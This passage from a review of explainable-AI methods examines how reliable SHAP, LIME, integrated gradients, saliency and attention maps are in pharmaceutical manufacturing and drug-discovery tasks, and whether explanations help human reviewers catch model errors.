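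The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects of its inputs, it bases each input's attribution on that input's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as advantages.

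In plain words, choose any case, any input, and any two rival descriptions of how the model responds when that input changes moderately, such as "the prediction rises" and "the prediction falls". If the model could be any member of a reasonably flexible family, no rule that uses only the attributions can reliably tell which description is true. Formally,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

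which a coin toss also achieves. Both terms are worst cases. If a rule recognises every "rising" model with a probability of at least 80%, there are "falling" models that it recognises with a probability of at most 20%.

The proof works because completeness ties the attribution to the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the case under review. The model can be kept fixed near the case and changed elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. For a model with a single input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Two such models could both predict 80% dissolution at a compression force of 12 kilonewtons and both average 80% over past batches, even if one model's prediction rises with force near 12 kilonewtons and the other's falls. Force would get a SHAP value of zero in both.

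Kumar and colleagues had already given a similar example, the curve $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ with an input that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x = 1$ is 2, so the SHAP value there is +2. The curve peaks at $x = 1$, so any change in the input lowers the output. But a reviewer who sees an above-average input with a positive attribution might expect a further increase to raise the output.

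The theorem has three main conditions:

- The family of possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces joined together. Ordinary neural networks qualify, but a linear formula does not.
- The input must vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values.
- Some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the reviewer is asking about.

A neural network trained on temperatures and pressures would normally meet all three.

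This is a worst-case result, and attributions may be more reliable for trained models than for the ones a mathematician can construct. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined less extreme cases. For a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the curve's actual slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, such as wine origin and credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and took 20 test cases. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. Then they checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising the input raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input.

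SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, presumably because they use only the model's behavior near the case being explained. On images, where each pixel was an input, no method did much better than chance. The tabular result matters more for process monitoring, and it reverses the usual ranking, in which many people put SHAP first for its mathematical guarantees.

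SHAP correctly divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. It was never meant to predict how the model responds when those inputs change, but people use it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result. A sponsor could rely on such a finding to admit more patients. The theorem doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong, and it may not apply directly, since a criterion is often either kept or dropped. But a value near zero can't support the conclusion on its own, because positive and negative effects may have cancelled out.

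Despite the theorem, all these methods recover a linear model exactly, and gradients reliably show the effect of a small enough change. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. Suppose the question is whether a change of up to 5% in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this 92% of the time for a single input. For ten inputs changing together, it takes about 20,000 trials to get above 90%, or 20 seconds for a model that runs in a millisecond. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach is impractical for whole images. But a reviewer who wants to know whether this batch would pass with less compression force can find out in a few runs,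 without using an attribution method.

### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

Most people would expect an input that made no difference to a prediction to get a score of zero. Since 2023 a group around Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang has published models for which exact SHAP values break this expectation. A small one appears in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Rescaled to tablets, it could look like this:

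| Coating | Cured after coating? | Predicted % dissolved |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 90 |
| A | Yes | 90 |
| B | No | 75 |
| B | Yes | 95 |

The model predicts 90% for the batch under review, which has coating A and was cured. The coating alone guarantees this prediction, because the model predicts 90% for all tablets with coating A, whether or not they were cured.

If all four combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 87.5%. Adding the coating first raises it to 90%, a gain of 2.5 points. Adding the curing first raises it to 92.5%, and adding the coating then lowers it to 90%, a loss of 2.5 points. The coating's SHAP value averages these two changes, so it is zero, and the curing is credited with the whole 2.5-point increase over the average. Because the two inputs are independent, the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP give the same values, and switching between them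 doesn't help.

The score for curing comes entirely from tablets with coating B, where curing matters a great deal, but this batch doesn't have coating B. Kumar and colleagues found a related problem with models that multiply independent inputs centred on zero: the inputs get equal scores, however different their sizes. If the inputs are 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets a score of 5.

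Huang and Marques-Silva call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. In the example, the coating is relevant and the curing is not. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that an irrelevant input can get a non-zero score and can outrank a relevant one, and that a relevant input can get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) then proved that such misrankings exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

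These examples were all yes-or-no functions. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended them to inputs with more than two values and models with more than two classes. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) added models with numerical outputs, including some whose output can't jump when an input changes slightly.

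A more serious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a conflict between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that the smallest set of changes that would alter a prediction never includes an irrelevant input. In the tablet example, changing the coating alters the prediction, but changing the curing doesn't. This is a good argument for a reviewer deciding about one batch. It is less convincing for a data scientist who wants to know how the model treats curing in general, because then the tablets with coating B matter.

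Létoffé and colleagues (2026) quote a reply from SHAP users who acknowledge the criticism but point to SHAP's record in leading journals and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues fairly respond that popularity can't establish rigour, but their response doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

The group no longer wants to abandon Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the fault to the function $v$, which SHAP defines as an average prediction. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose a new definition of $v$ in *The Explanation Game*. The 2026 paper's version sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the inputs in $S$ guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. The coating then gets a score of 1 and the curing gets 0.

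The 2026 paper also compares the new scores with those of the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and one set of handwritten digits. It measures the overlap between the two rankings of the top five inputs, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two sets of scores are essentially uncorrelated, but their results are more mixed. The average overlap was 0 for the digits and 0.05 for one tabular dataset, compared with 0.70 and 0.84 for two others. So the conflict also occurs outside invented examples, and it varies a lot from one model to another.

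Low overlap doesn't prove that the new scores are better. For complex models, the new software only checks whether a set of inputs guarantees the prediction within a sample of cases, so the guarantee may not hold outside that sample.

### Heat maps from networks with random weights

A heat map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes another of their tests, in which they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it had no real link between image and label to learn.

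Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that were largely independent of the network's weights and training data. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, so its failure doesn't show that plain Grad-CAM fails. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed both checks. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods gave very similar maps whether the network was trained on correct or random labels.

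If an explanation method mostly traces edges in the image, its saliency map can look sensible regardless of what the network has learned. For example, a map of the edges of a zero looks like a zero. In vial inspection, a crack is an edge, so such a method would mark the crack even if the network had random weights, and an expert would find the map plausible.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the earlier result depends on the images and the task. When a picture contains a single object, every map tends to mark it. The paper therefore combined several objects in one picture and trained one network to recognise a digit and another to recognise a shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps marked the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. A company that tests its heat maps on close-ups of single cracks could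 therefore reject a good method. Pictures that also contain a label, a reflection and a bubble would make a fairer test.

Whether two maps count as similar also depends on the measure used. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that some similarity scores distinguished the maps of trained networks from those of randomised ones even when the maps looked nearly the same to a person. When a module's output goes to a human reviewer, how the maps look seems more important than how they score.

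Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image model designed to be easier to interpret, and found that randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal. The old and new maps were less similar by rank correlation than by Pearson correlation. Passing the test rules out a map that only traces edges, but a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the network does with the image.

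### Disagreement between methods and between runs

A company that runs two explanation methods on the same output will often get conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues studied this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement, turned the answers into numerical measures, and used these to analyse how often explanation methods disagree. Of those interviewed, 84% said they had run into the problem in their daily work. They call for evaluation measures to help people recognise the more reliable explanation when two conflict.

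Two methods can disagree and both be correct. The dryer's 6 and 0 and its 3 and 3 are correct answers to different questions. But a reviewer who sees only one of them can't tell that the other exists. Another risk is that people choose whichever explanation they find most plausible.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the core model so that different explanation methods agree more. This could make the model simpler and easier to explain, but the methods could also agree on a wrong explanation. In a GxP setting, the company would also have to validate the retrained core model.

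LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction each time it runs. *S-LIME* (2021) ran it 100 times on the same model and the same case from a breast cancer dataset. Only three features appeared consistently, and the rest varied considerably. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) traces such differences to the random sampling of altered copies of the case. Selecting only a few features adds to the instability, because a tiny change in the data can replace one feature in the list with another.

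*BayLIME* (2020) points out that querying the core model fewer times is the best way to speed LIME up, but makes the explanations less consistent. S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide how many copies each case needs. This is more sensible than using a fixed number, but the hardest cases will take the longest, which could be a problem on a production line.

With a fixed random seed, the reviewer would always see the same list of features, but another seed might have produced different ones. Even a list that stayed the same for every seed could mislead because, as Raskutti and colleagues point out, a stable result can still answer the wrong question.

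## How well do explanations hold up in drug development and manufacturing tasks?

The clearest evidence comes from models that predict the properties of molecules, because researchers can plant a known answer in the data and check whether an explanation method finds it. In the strictest of these tests, two popular methods mostly did no better than chance, and the best method's results depended on a detail of the network that did not affect its predictions. Papers on vial inspection and spray drying recommend explanations mainly to build trust and satisfy regulators, but achieving either would not show that the explanations are correct.

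### Molecules with a planted answer

A toxicology model may treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. A graph neural network passes information along the bonds, so that each atom's numbers reflect its surroundings, and then combines the numbers from all the atoms into one prediction. The explanation module gives each atom a score, and software colours the atoms by score. A chemist can then see whether a nitro group, for example, seems to have led to a "toxic" result.

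Real toxicity data label whole molecules, not atoms, so they can't be used to check whether an explanation has coloured the right atoms. Benchmark designers therefore use simpler labels, such as "contains boron", for which the boron atoms are the right answer. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) describes the seven tasks in *B-XAIC*, a benchmark of this kind with 50,000 molecules. They include finding boron, phosphorus, halogens, indole rings, and PAINS, which are fragments known for giving misleading positives in laboratory screens.

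The usual metric is the AUROC. Among all pairs of atoms with one inside the planted fragment and one outside it, this is the fraction in which the inside atom has the higher score. Random scores average 0.5 and a perfect explanation gets 1. A ten-atom molecule with a three-atom fragment has 21 such pairs, so one pair in the wrong order lowers the AUROC to 0.95.

Early results were encouraging. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) used attribution scores that McCloskey and colleagues designed in 2019. On tasks where one fragment determined the label, the trained networks predicted perfectly and the attribution methods consistently beat random scores. The paper concluded that the networks had probably learned the right fragments and that the methods could find them.

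That is a reasonable conclusion when the explanation marks the planted fragment, since it would rarely do so by chance. A miss is much harder to interpret. Suppose a dataset has 500 compounds with a nitro group, all of which also contain chlorine, and 500 compounds with neither. A network that relies only on chlorine will classify every compound correctly, including those held back for testing. A faithful explanation of that network marks the chlorine and scores badly because the answer key lists the nitro group, while an unfaithful one that marks the nitro group gets full marks. So when the model is accurate but the benchmark counts the attribution as wrong, either the module has failed or it has exposed a shortcut, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

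*B-XAIC* recommends explaining only the most accurate network, which is a partial remedy. This makes the model less likely to be at fault, but it would not exclude the chlorine network, which is also 100% accurate.

### Networks with weights set by hand

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed the ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network detects one chemical fragment and uses nothing else. Like a logic circuit, each network passes an atom's message to its neighbour only if both atoms and the bond between them fit the pattern, then checks whether any atom has collected all the required messages. Each network classified millions of real molecules without error, including molecules chosen because they resemble the fragment. If an explanation of such a network marks the wrong atoms, the error comes from the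 explanation method.

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which search for a small part of the graph that accounts for the prediction, mostly did no better than random scores. Integrated gradients did best, and simpler gradient methods and sampled Shapley values also clearly beat the two graph explainers. Integrated gradients still made mistakes, and in one molecule it scored a ring carbon outside the fragment higher than an NH₂ group inside it. The baseline can't have caused this error, because blanking out an atom in these networks has the same effect as removing it.

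The final step turned out to matter a great deal. If $p_i$ is the strength of the match at atom $i$, the two versions that Matuszek and colleagues tried are

$$r_1 = \max_i\, p_i, \qquad r_2 = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \prod_i \max(0,\, 1 - p_i)\Big)$$

Both versions give a positive output exactly when some atom matches, and both classified the molecules perfectly. But integrated gradients performed differently on them, partly because the first version takes a maximum, which sends the gradient through only one atom. In the second version, with one matching atom, the output rises to 1 as $p$ rises to 1 and stays there, so at $p = 3$ the gradient is zero and a plain gradient map is blank. This may be why some methods returned blank explanations for one of the fragments.

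Matuszek and colleagues then built a network that reliably detects its target fragment but makes integrated gradients spread the attribution across the whole molecule. This is the most worrying result for a drug maker, because an explanation module that worked well on one version of a model could fail on the next even if the predictions stayed the same, and no accuracy test would reveal the failure.

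The benchmark is limited because none of its planted fragments contains a ring, although rings are very common in drugs, and because its network is a hand-built logic circuit, which is unusual. Matuszek and colleagues don't claim that the same failures are equally common, or occur at all, in other designs. Their results show that these methods can fail when the right answer is certain, but not how often they fail on a trained toxicology model.

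They also tested molecules without the fragment, where no atom's score should stand out from the rest. A blank explanation passes that test automatically, so a good result on these molecules means little unless the method also finds the fragment when it is there.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even with a planted fragment, evaluators have to decide what counts as a correct explanation. Suppose a 12-atom molecule contains two copies of a three-atom fragment, and an explanation scores the atoms of one copy 1 and all other atoms 0. Matuszek and colleagues count the atoms of both copies as the correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. The 2021 evaluation compared the explanation with each valid answer and kept the best score, which here is 1. Neither rule is obviously better, because the network detects both copies but removing either one alone would not change its prediction.

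A more serious case involves a network trained on measured solubility in water, part of a benchmark that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues published in 2020. The answer key for its explanations came from a formula for logP, a related but different property that describes how a compound divides between water and an oily solvent. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) found that one family of attribution methods did poorly on this task and gave the task's design as the reason. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the network would score lower wherever solubility and logP depend on different atoms. The paper suggests training a network on logP instead, so that the answer key matches the property being predicted.

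### From atoms to fragments

Chemists think in fragments, so some modules add up the atom scores within each fragment and report the most important one. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) points out that there are several ways to do the sum. The software can let positive and negative scores cancel out or add up their sizes, and it can divide by the number of atoms or not. The choice can decide which fragment comes first, as in this invented molecule:

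| Fragment | Atom scores | Sum | Sum of sizes | Sum per atom | Sizes per atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring system | ten atoms at +0.4 | **4** | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nitro group | three atoms at +1 | 3 | 3 | **1** | 1 |
| Side chain | +1.5, −1.5, +1.5, −1.5 | 0 | **6** | 0 | **1.5** |

Each fragment ranks first under at least one method, even though the atom scores stay the same. A company that reports fragments to its reviewers therefore needs to keep the method fixed, along with the other settings.

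The same paper uses a "fragment hit rate", the share of molecules whose top fragment belongs to a class that published chemistry links to the drug target. It correctly labels this a measure of plausibility. The explanations that would be most useful to a company lower the hit rate. If a model has learned to rely on chlorine, for example, a module that faithfully shows this will score worse.

### Heat maps of vials

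Visible particles and related concerns accounted for 33% of FDA recall notices for sterile injectables between 2017 and 2021, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection*, a University of Vienna master's thesis (Gassenbauer, 2025). Gassenbauer recommends showing heat maps in the inspection software so that experts can check the model's decisions. He also describes a validation case study by Veillon in which the test records include heat maps for the test images. Veillon's other tests measure performance on images from a test kit that the network has never seen, false rejects in larger samples, and results against human inspectors on a physical kit of defective vials. A system can fail these performance tests, but it can't fail on its heat maps unless the company decides beforehand how much of the marked area has to lie on the defect.

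A defect kit makes such a target possible because the location of each crack is known. But the result would have the same weakness as the molecular benchmarks. If the heat map misses the crack, the module may be wrong or the model may be using something else. A hit is also weaker evidence than it is for molecules, because a map that merely traces edges will find most cracks. Editing the crack out of the image and running the model again would help show whether the model relies on it. If the model still rejects the vial, it was responding to something other than the crack. Gassenbauer lists a similar technique, the visual counterfactual, among the options for inspection.

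Small particles are another difficulty for Grad-CAM. If a 224-pixel image shows 28 millimetres of a vial, a 16-pixel Grad-CAM cell covers 2 millimetres, while a quarter-millimetre particle is two pixels wide. Gassenbauer suggests that Grad-CAM can help show which features distinguish a bubble from a particle, but it could hardly do so if both were in the same cell. Cropping or enlarging the image before it reaches the network would help.

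Heat maps are best at exposing shortcuts confined to one part of the image. If a model rejects vials because of a mould mark in the glass or a crooked label, the map can mark that spot and a reviewer can see that something is wrong. Lighting affects the whole image, so for the model that learned to recognise the laboratory bench, a faithful map might show a vague glow everywhere, or might still be brightest at the crack if the glass reflects the light there. Comparing the average brightness of the cracked and good images would be a much simpler way to find the problem.

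### Dryers and spectra

Spray drying turns a liquid into powder by spraying it into hot gas. In *Recent Developments in Pharmaceutical Spray Drying*, Wahab, Alshamsi and colleagues (2025) review models of the process, including some that predict the particle size of drug powders with errors of 7.7% to 18.6%. They also write that SHAP analyses indicate which inputs, such as the atomising air or the solids in the feed, "dominantly control" particle shape.

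To say that a process setting controls an outcome is to make a causal claim, and whether SHAP can support it depends on where the data came from. In a designed experiment, engineers set the inlet temperature, feed rate and air flow independently, for example by running all eight combinations of high and low. The settings are then uncorrelated, so the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP agree. Because the engineers changed the settings deliberately, the data can also support causal conclusions. Routine production data have neither advantage, since operators tend to adjust several settings together. Even in a designed experiment, the model's inputs become correlated if they also include the outlet temperature, which rises with the inlet temperature.

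Spectra are an extreme case of correlated inputs. Manufacturers often measure moisture by shining near-infrared light on a powder and recording how much it absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths. Suppose absorbance at 50 neighbouring wavelengths rises and falls together with the water content. One model averages all 50 and another uses only one, and their predictions are identical. As with the dryer's two temperatures, conditional SHAP splits the credit equally in both models, 2% per wavelength. Marginal SHAP does the same for the first model but gives 100% to the single wavelength used by the second. A chemist would find all these explanations plausible because every one of the 50 wavelengths tracks water content, but only marginal SHAP shows that a detector fault at one wavelength could ruin the second model's prediction.

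Neither the FDA nor the EMA has made explainable AI compulsory, although Wahab and colleagues say that regulators mandate it. They also cite the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as giving people a right to explanations of the models used in spray drying, but that law covers personal data and decisions that affect individuals, not a dryer's temperature setting.

### SHAP in a medicines supply chain

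Moroke and Lebele (2026) argue in *SpectralGuard* that SHAP can fail when a supply network splits, even if the model and software work normally. Their setting is South Africa's programme for distributing long-term medicines, where models help forecast demand and decide what to buy. SHAP compares each case with background data. If power cuts or a currency crisis split the network into pieces, the recent data may come only from the piece that is still trading. SHAP then compares the case with a local average instead of a national one, and drawing more samples from the same piece doesn't correct this.

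Moroke and Lebele measure how well connected the network is with a number called $\lambda_2$, which falls to zero when the network splits. Their correction, λ-SHAP, blends today's SHAP values with the average values from a stable period in the past:

$$\hat\phi^{\lambda}_i = \lambda_2\,\hat\phi^{\text{SHAP}}_i + (1-\lambda_2)\,\bar\phi_i$$

They tested it on an invented linear model with ten inputs, for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. The table shows the mean squared error of each method:

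| State of the network | Standard SHAP | λ-SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy ($\lambda_2 = 0.50$) | 0.829 | 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Strained ($\lambda_2 = 0.28$) | 0.888 | 0.117 | 0.019 |
| Collapsed ($\lambda_2 = 0.08$) | 0.940 | 0.093 | 0.021 |

λ-SHAP cut the error by 71% to 90%, but conditional SHAP, an existing method, cut it by about 97% to 98%. Moroke and Lebele reply that conditional SHAP had ideal conditions here and that λ-SHAP was more stable on other data. They also admit that stability alone doesn't show quality, because a method that always gave the historical average would be perfectly stable.

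Their results raise two further doubts. Standard SHAP's error rose by only 13% between the healthy and the collapsed network, so most of it was there before anything collapsed. The benefit of λ-SHAP may also have little to do with the network. The historical average in this test was zero, so λ-SHAP simply shrank every value towards zero. If standard SHAP's errors are unrelated to the true values, the error of λ-SHAP should be

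$$(1-\lambda_2)^2\,V + \lambda_2^2\,E$$

where $E$ is the error of standard SHAP and $V$ is the average squared size of the true values. All three rows of the table fit a $V$ of roughly 0.1. That is also the error of an explanation that gives every input a zero every time. Such an explanation would have beaten λ-SHAP in the healthy network and roughly matched it in the other two.

The correction also makes the explanation less faithful to the current output. Suppose port delays contribute 10 points to today's recommendation but contributed 1 point on average in the past. With $\lambda_2$ at 0.08, λ-SHAP gives their contribution as 1.7 points, so a procurement officer would see a normal-looking chart during a crisis. Moroke and Lebele recognise this "false-safety risk" and want people to review decisions made while the network is in its worst state.

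The real data in the study are 3,227 business days of power-cut records and exchange rates, which drive a simulated supply network. The paper states that no SHAP values were computed on real procurement data. Exchange-rate volatility stood in for them, and it crossed an instability threshold 12 times between March and June 2020. The paper reports these as crossings by standard SHAP and links them to 12 procurement cycles that auditors could not certify. A field study is planned for 2027.

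The study does support a modest warning that background data from an unrepresentative part of a network can distort SHAP values. According to the paper, its theorem doesn't apply if a fixed outside background is available. A company that keeps an approved background dataset under change control would therefore avoid this failure without measuring $\lambda_2$, though it would still need to check periodically that the dataset suits its purpose.

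### Adverse-event reports and shortcuts in text

The best argument for explanation modules is that they sometimes expose a shortcut that accuracy tests miss. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to sort online discussion posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The test posts had the same kind of headers, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

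A model that sorts adverse-event reports could easily go wrong in the same way. If hospitals send most of the serious reports on one standard form and patients send most of the mild ones through an app, the model might learn to treat the form's printed headings as a sign of seriousness. It would do well on past reports but give a low priority to a heart attack that a patient reports through the app. LIME could show the headings among the most important words. Staff could confirm the problem by deleting the headings and running the model again, which takes a few seconds and doesn't rely on LIME being right.

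Some shortcuts are harder to recognise. Researchers who look for new uses of drugs often train models on large graphs that link drugs, proteins and diseases. Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, warn that a faithful explanation of such a model may emphasise proteins simply because they have many links or have been studied heavily. A biologist could mistake this emphasis for evidence of a mechanism, because a well-known protein usually seems plausible. Checking the explanation against a database of known biology may not help if the model was trained on the same facts, so they want researchers to look for that overlap first. The warning makes sense, although their review does not test the criteria it proposes.

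In both examples, the explanation was useful, or could have been, because it was faithful to the model and someone was willing to believe an odd result. The same was true when integrated gradients revealed the design flaw in Sundararajan and colleagues' drug-discovery network. A reviewer who blames the explanation module for every strange result will miss shortcuts the model has learned.

### Attention maps

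Many newer networks contain attention weights, which set how much each part of the input counts when the network combines them. Software can display these weights as a map over a molecule or a protein. Because the network really uses the weights, an attention map looks more trustworthy than a post-hoc explanation. But a weight is only one factor in the calculation. Suppose a network scores a molecule by multiplying each atom's weight by a value and adding up the results:

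| Atom | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 8 | 0.80 |

The map highlights atom A, but atom C supplies three quarters of the score. In a real network, each atom's values also mix in information from other atoms. After three rounds of message passing, they can reflect a group three bonds away, so a highlighted atom may not be the one that matters to the prediction.

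Ramadurai and Banerjee (2026) are more optimistic in *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. They say the FDA and EMA expect scientific reasoning that links a prediction to a mechanism, and that networks with several layers of attention meet this need because companies can include the attention maps in their submissions. The paper is a narrative review, so this claim rests on what such maps display, not on the authors' own experiment. The maps also show which atoms influenced a prediction, not the mechanism behind it. Ramadurai and Banerjee acknowledge this limit for immune-related liver injury, where current methods can highlight inputs but usually can't reconstruct the chain of causes.

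Cai and Liu (2026), in *From Algorithms to Assets*, are more cautious about one such network, TransformerCPI, which predicts whether a compound will interact with a protein. They list its attention maps as an advantage, but note that the highlighted regions may not match the exact binding sites. As with the molecular benchmarks, a mismatch could mean either that the map is unfaithful or that the network has learned something other than binding.

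Ramadurai and Banerjee's own example of established regulatory practice comes from ICH M7, an international guideline on impurities that may damage DNA, and doesn't depend on attention maps. Under the guideline, a company can replace certain bacterial tests with two computer predictions and a documented expert review. One prediction comes from a statistical model and the other from a system of expert rules, which identifies the chemical structure that triggered the alert. A chemist can look up the rule and disagree with it, and the second model provides a check that doesn't depend on an explanation of the first.

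## Do explanations help human reviewers catch the model's errors?

In most experiments, explanations help reviewers catch errors little, if at all. They tend to make people agree with a model more often, which improves decisions when the model is right but can make them worse when it is wrong. The clearest exception is an experiment at an electronics factory, where inspectors with heat maps overruled slightly more of the AI's mistakes than inspectors without them. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on this with pharmaceutical inspectors, quality staff or drug safety assessors, so the evidence comes from clinicians, pharmacists, factory workers and people recruited online.

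### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people say they rely on the model, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. Agreement is how often their final decision matches the model's output. The third is how often people decide correctly when the model is wrong, which matters most to a drug maker that uses a reviewer as a safeguard.

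Explanations can raise a reviewer's overall accuracy while reducing the share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 vials and gets 50 wrong. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 90% of the right outputs and overrules 60% of the wrong ones, which makes 885 correct decisions. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 96% of the right outputs but overrules only 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 932. Accuracy rises by almost five percentage points, but the reviewer misses 30 of the model's errors instead of 20. The model alone would get 950 right, more than with the reviewer in either case.

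Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI alone had nearly always done better than the people it was helping. In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Some newer projects make these two comparisons separately. One is *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, which compares each human-AI team both with the person alone and with whichever of the two does better alone.

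*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, teams of a human and an AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone, though the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, and better than either alone when the human was better than the AI.

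Some experiments can't show whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, because the AI in them never makes any. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, all the advice participants saw was correct.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. An inspector with automation bias might miss a cracked vial because the model did not flag it, or reject a sound vial because the model flagged it.

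Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a company would accept from a real product, so these figures don't carry over directly to practice, but they show that experience protects reviewers only partly.

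Explanations are supposed to counter this by giving the reviewer something to check, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong output could make the problem worse. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox".

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors in a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with it. They used an ordinary model for three of the six and a deliberately biased one for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps that explained the model's output.

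Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how many percentage points this changed with each kind of help:

| | Model only | Model and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered about two of the 11 lost points. The 95% confidence interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have had no effect, and even a 7.2-point improvement would not make up the full loss.

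According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these heat maps did highlight the irrelevant information the model was using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A data scientist who saw a pneumonia model responding to bone density would probably have stopped the project. The clinicians were busy diagnosing a patient, and may not have realised from a coloured patch over some bones that they should ignore the model. A faithful explanation can therefore fail as a safeguard in routine review even if it would work well at approval.

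### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help when people and the AI are about equally accurate, a case in which each can correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by a human expert.

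On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer. None of the explanations, including those written by an expert, did significantly better than showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Even so, 70% of people rated the AI's help on the beer reviews as useful when it came with the expert's explanations, compared with 57% when they saw only its answer and confidence.

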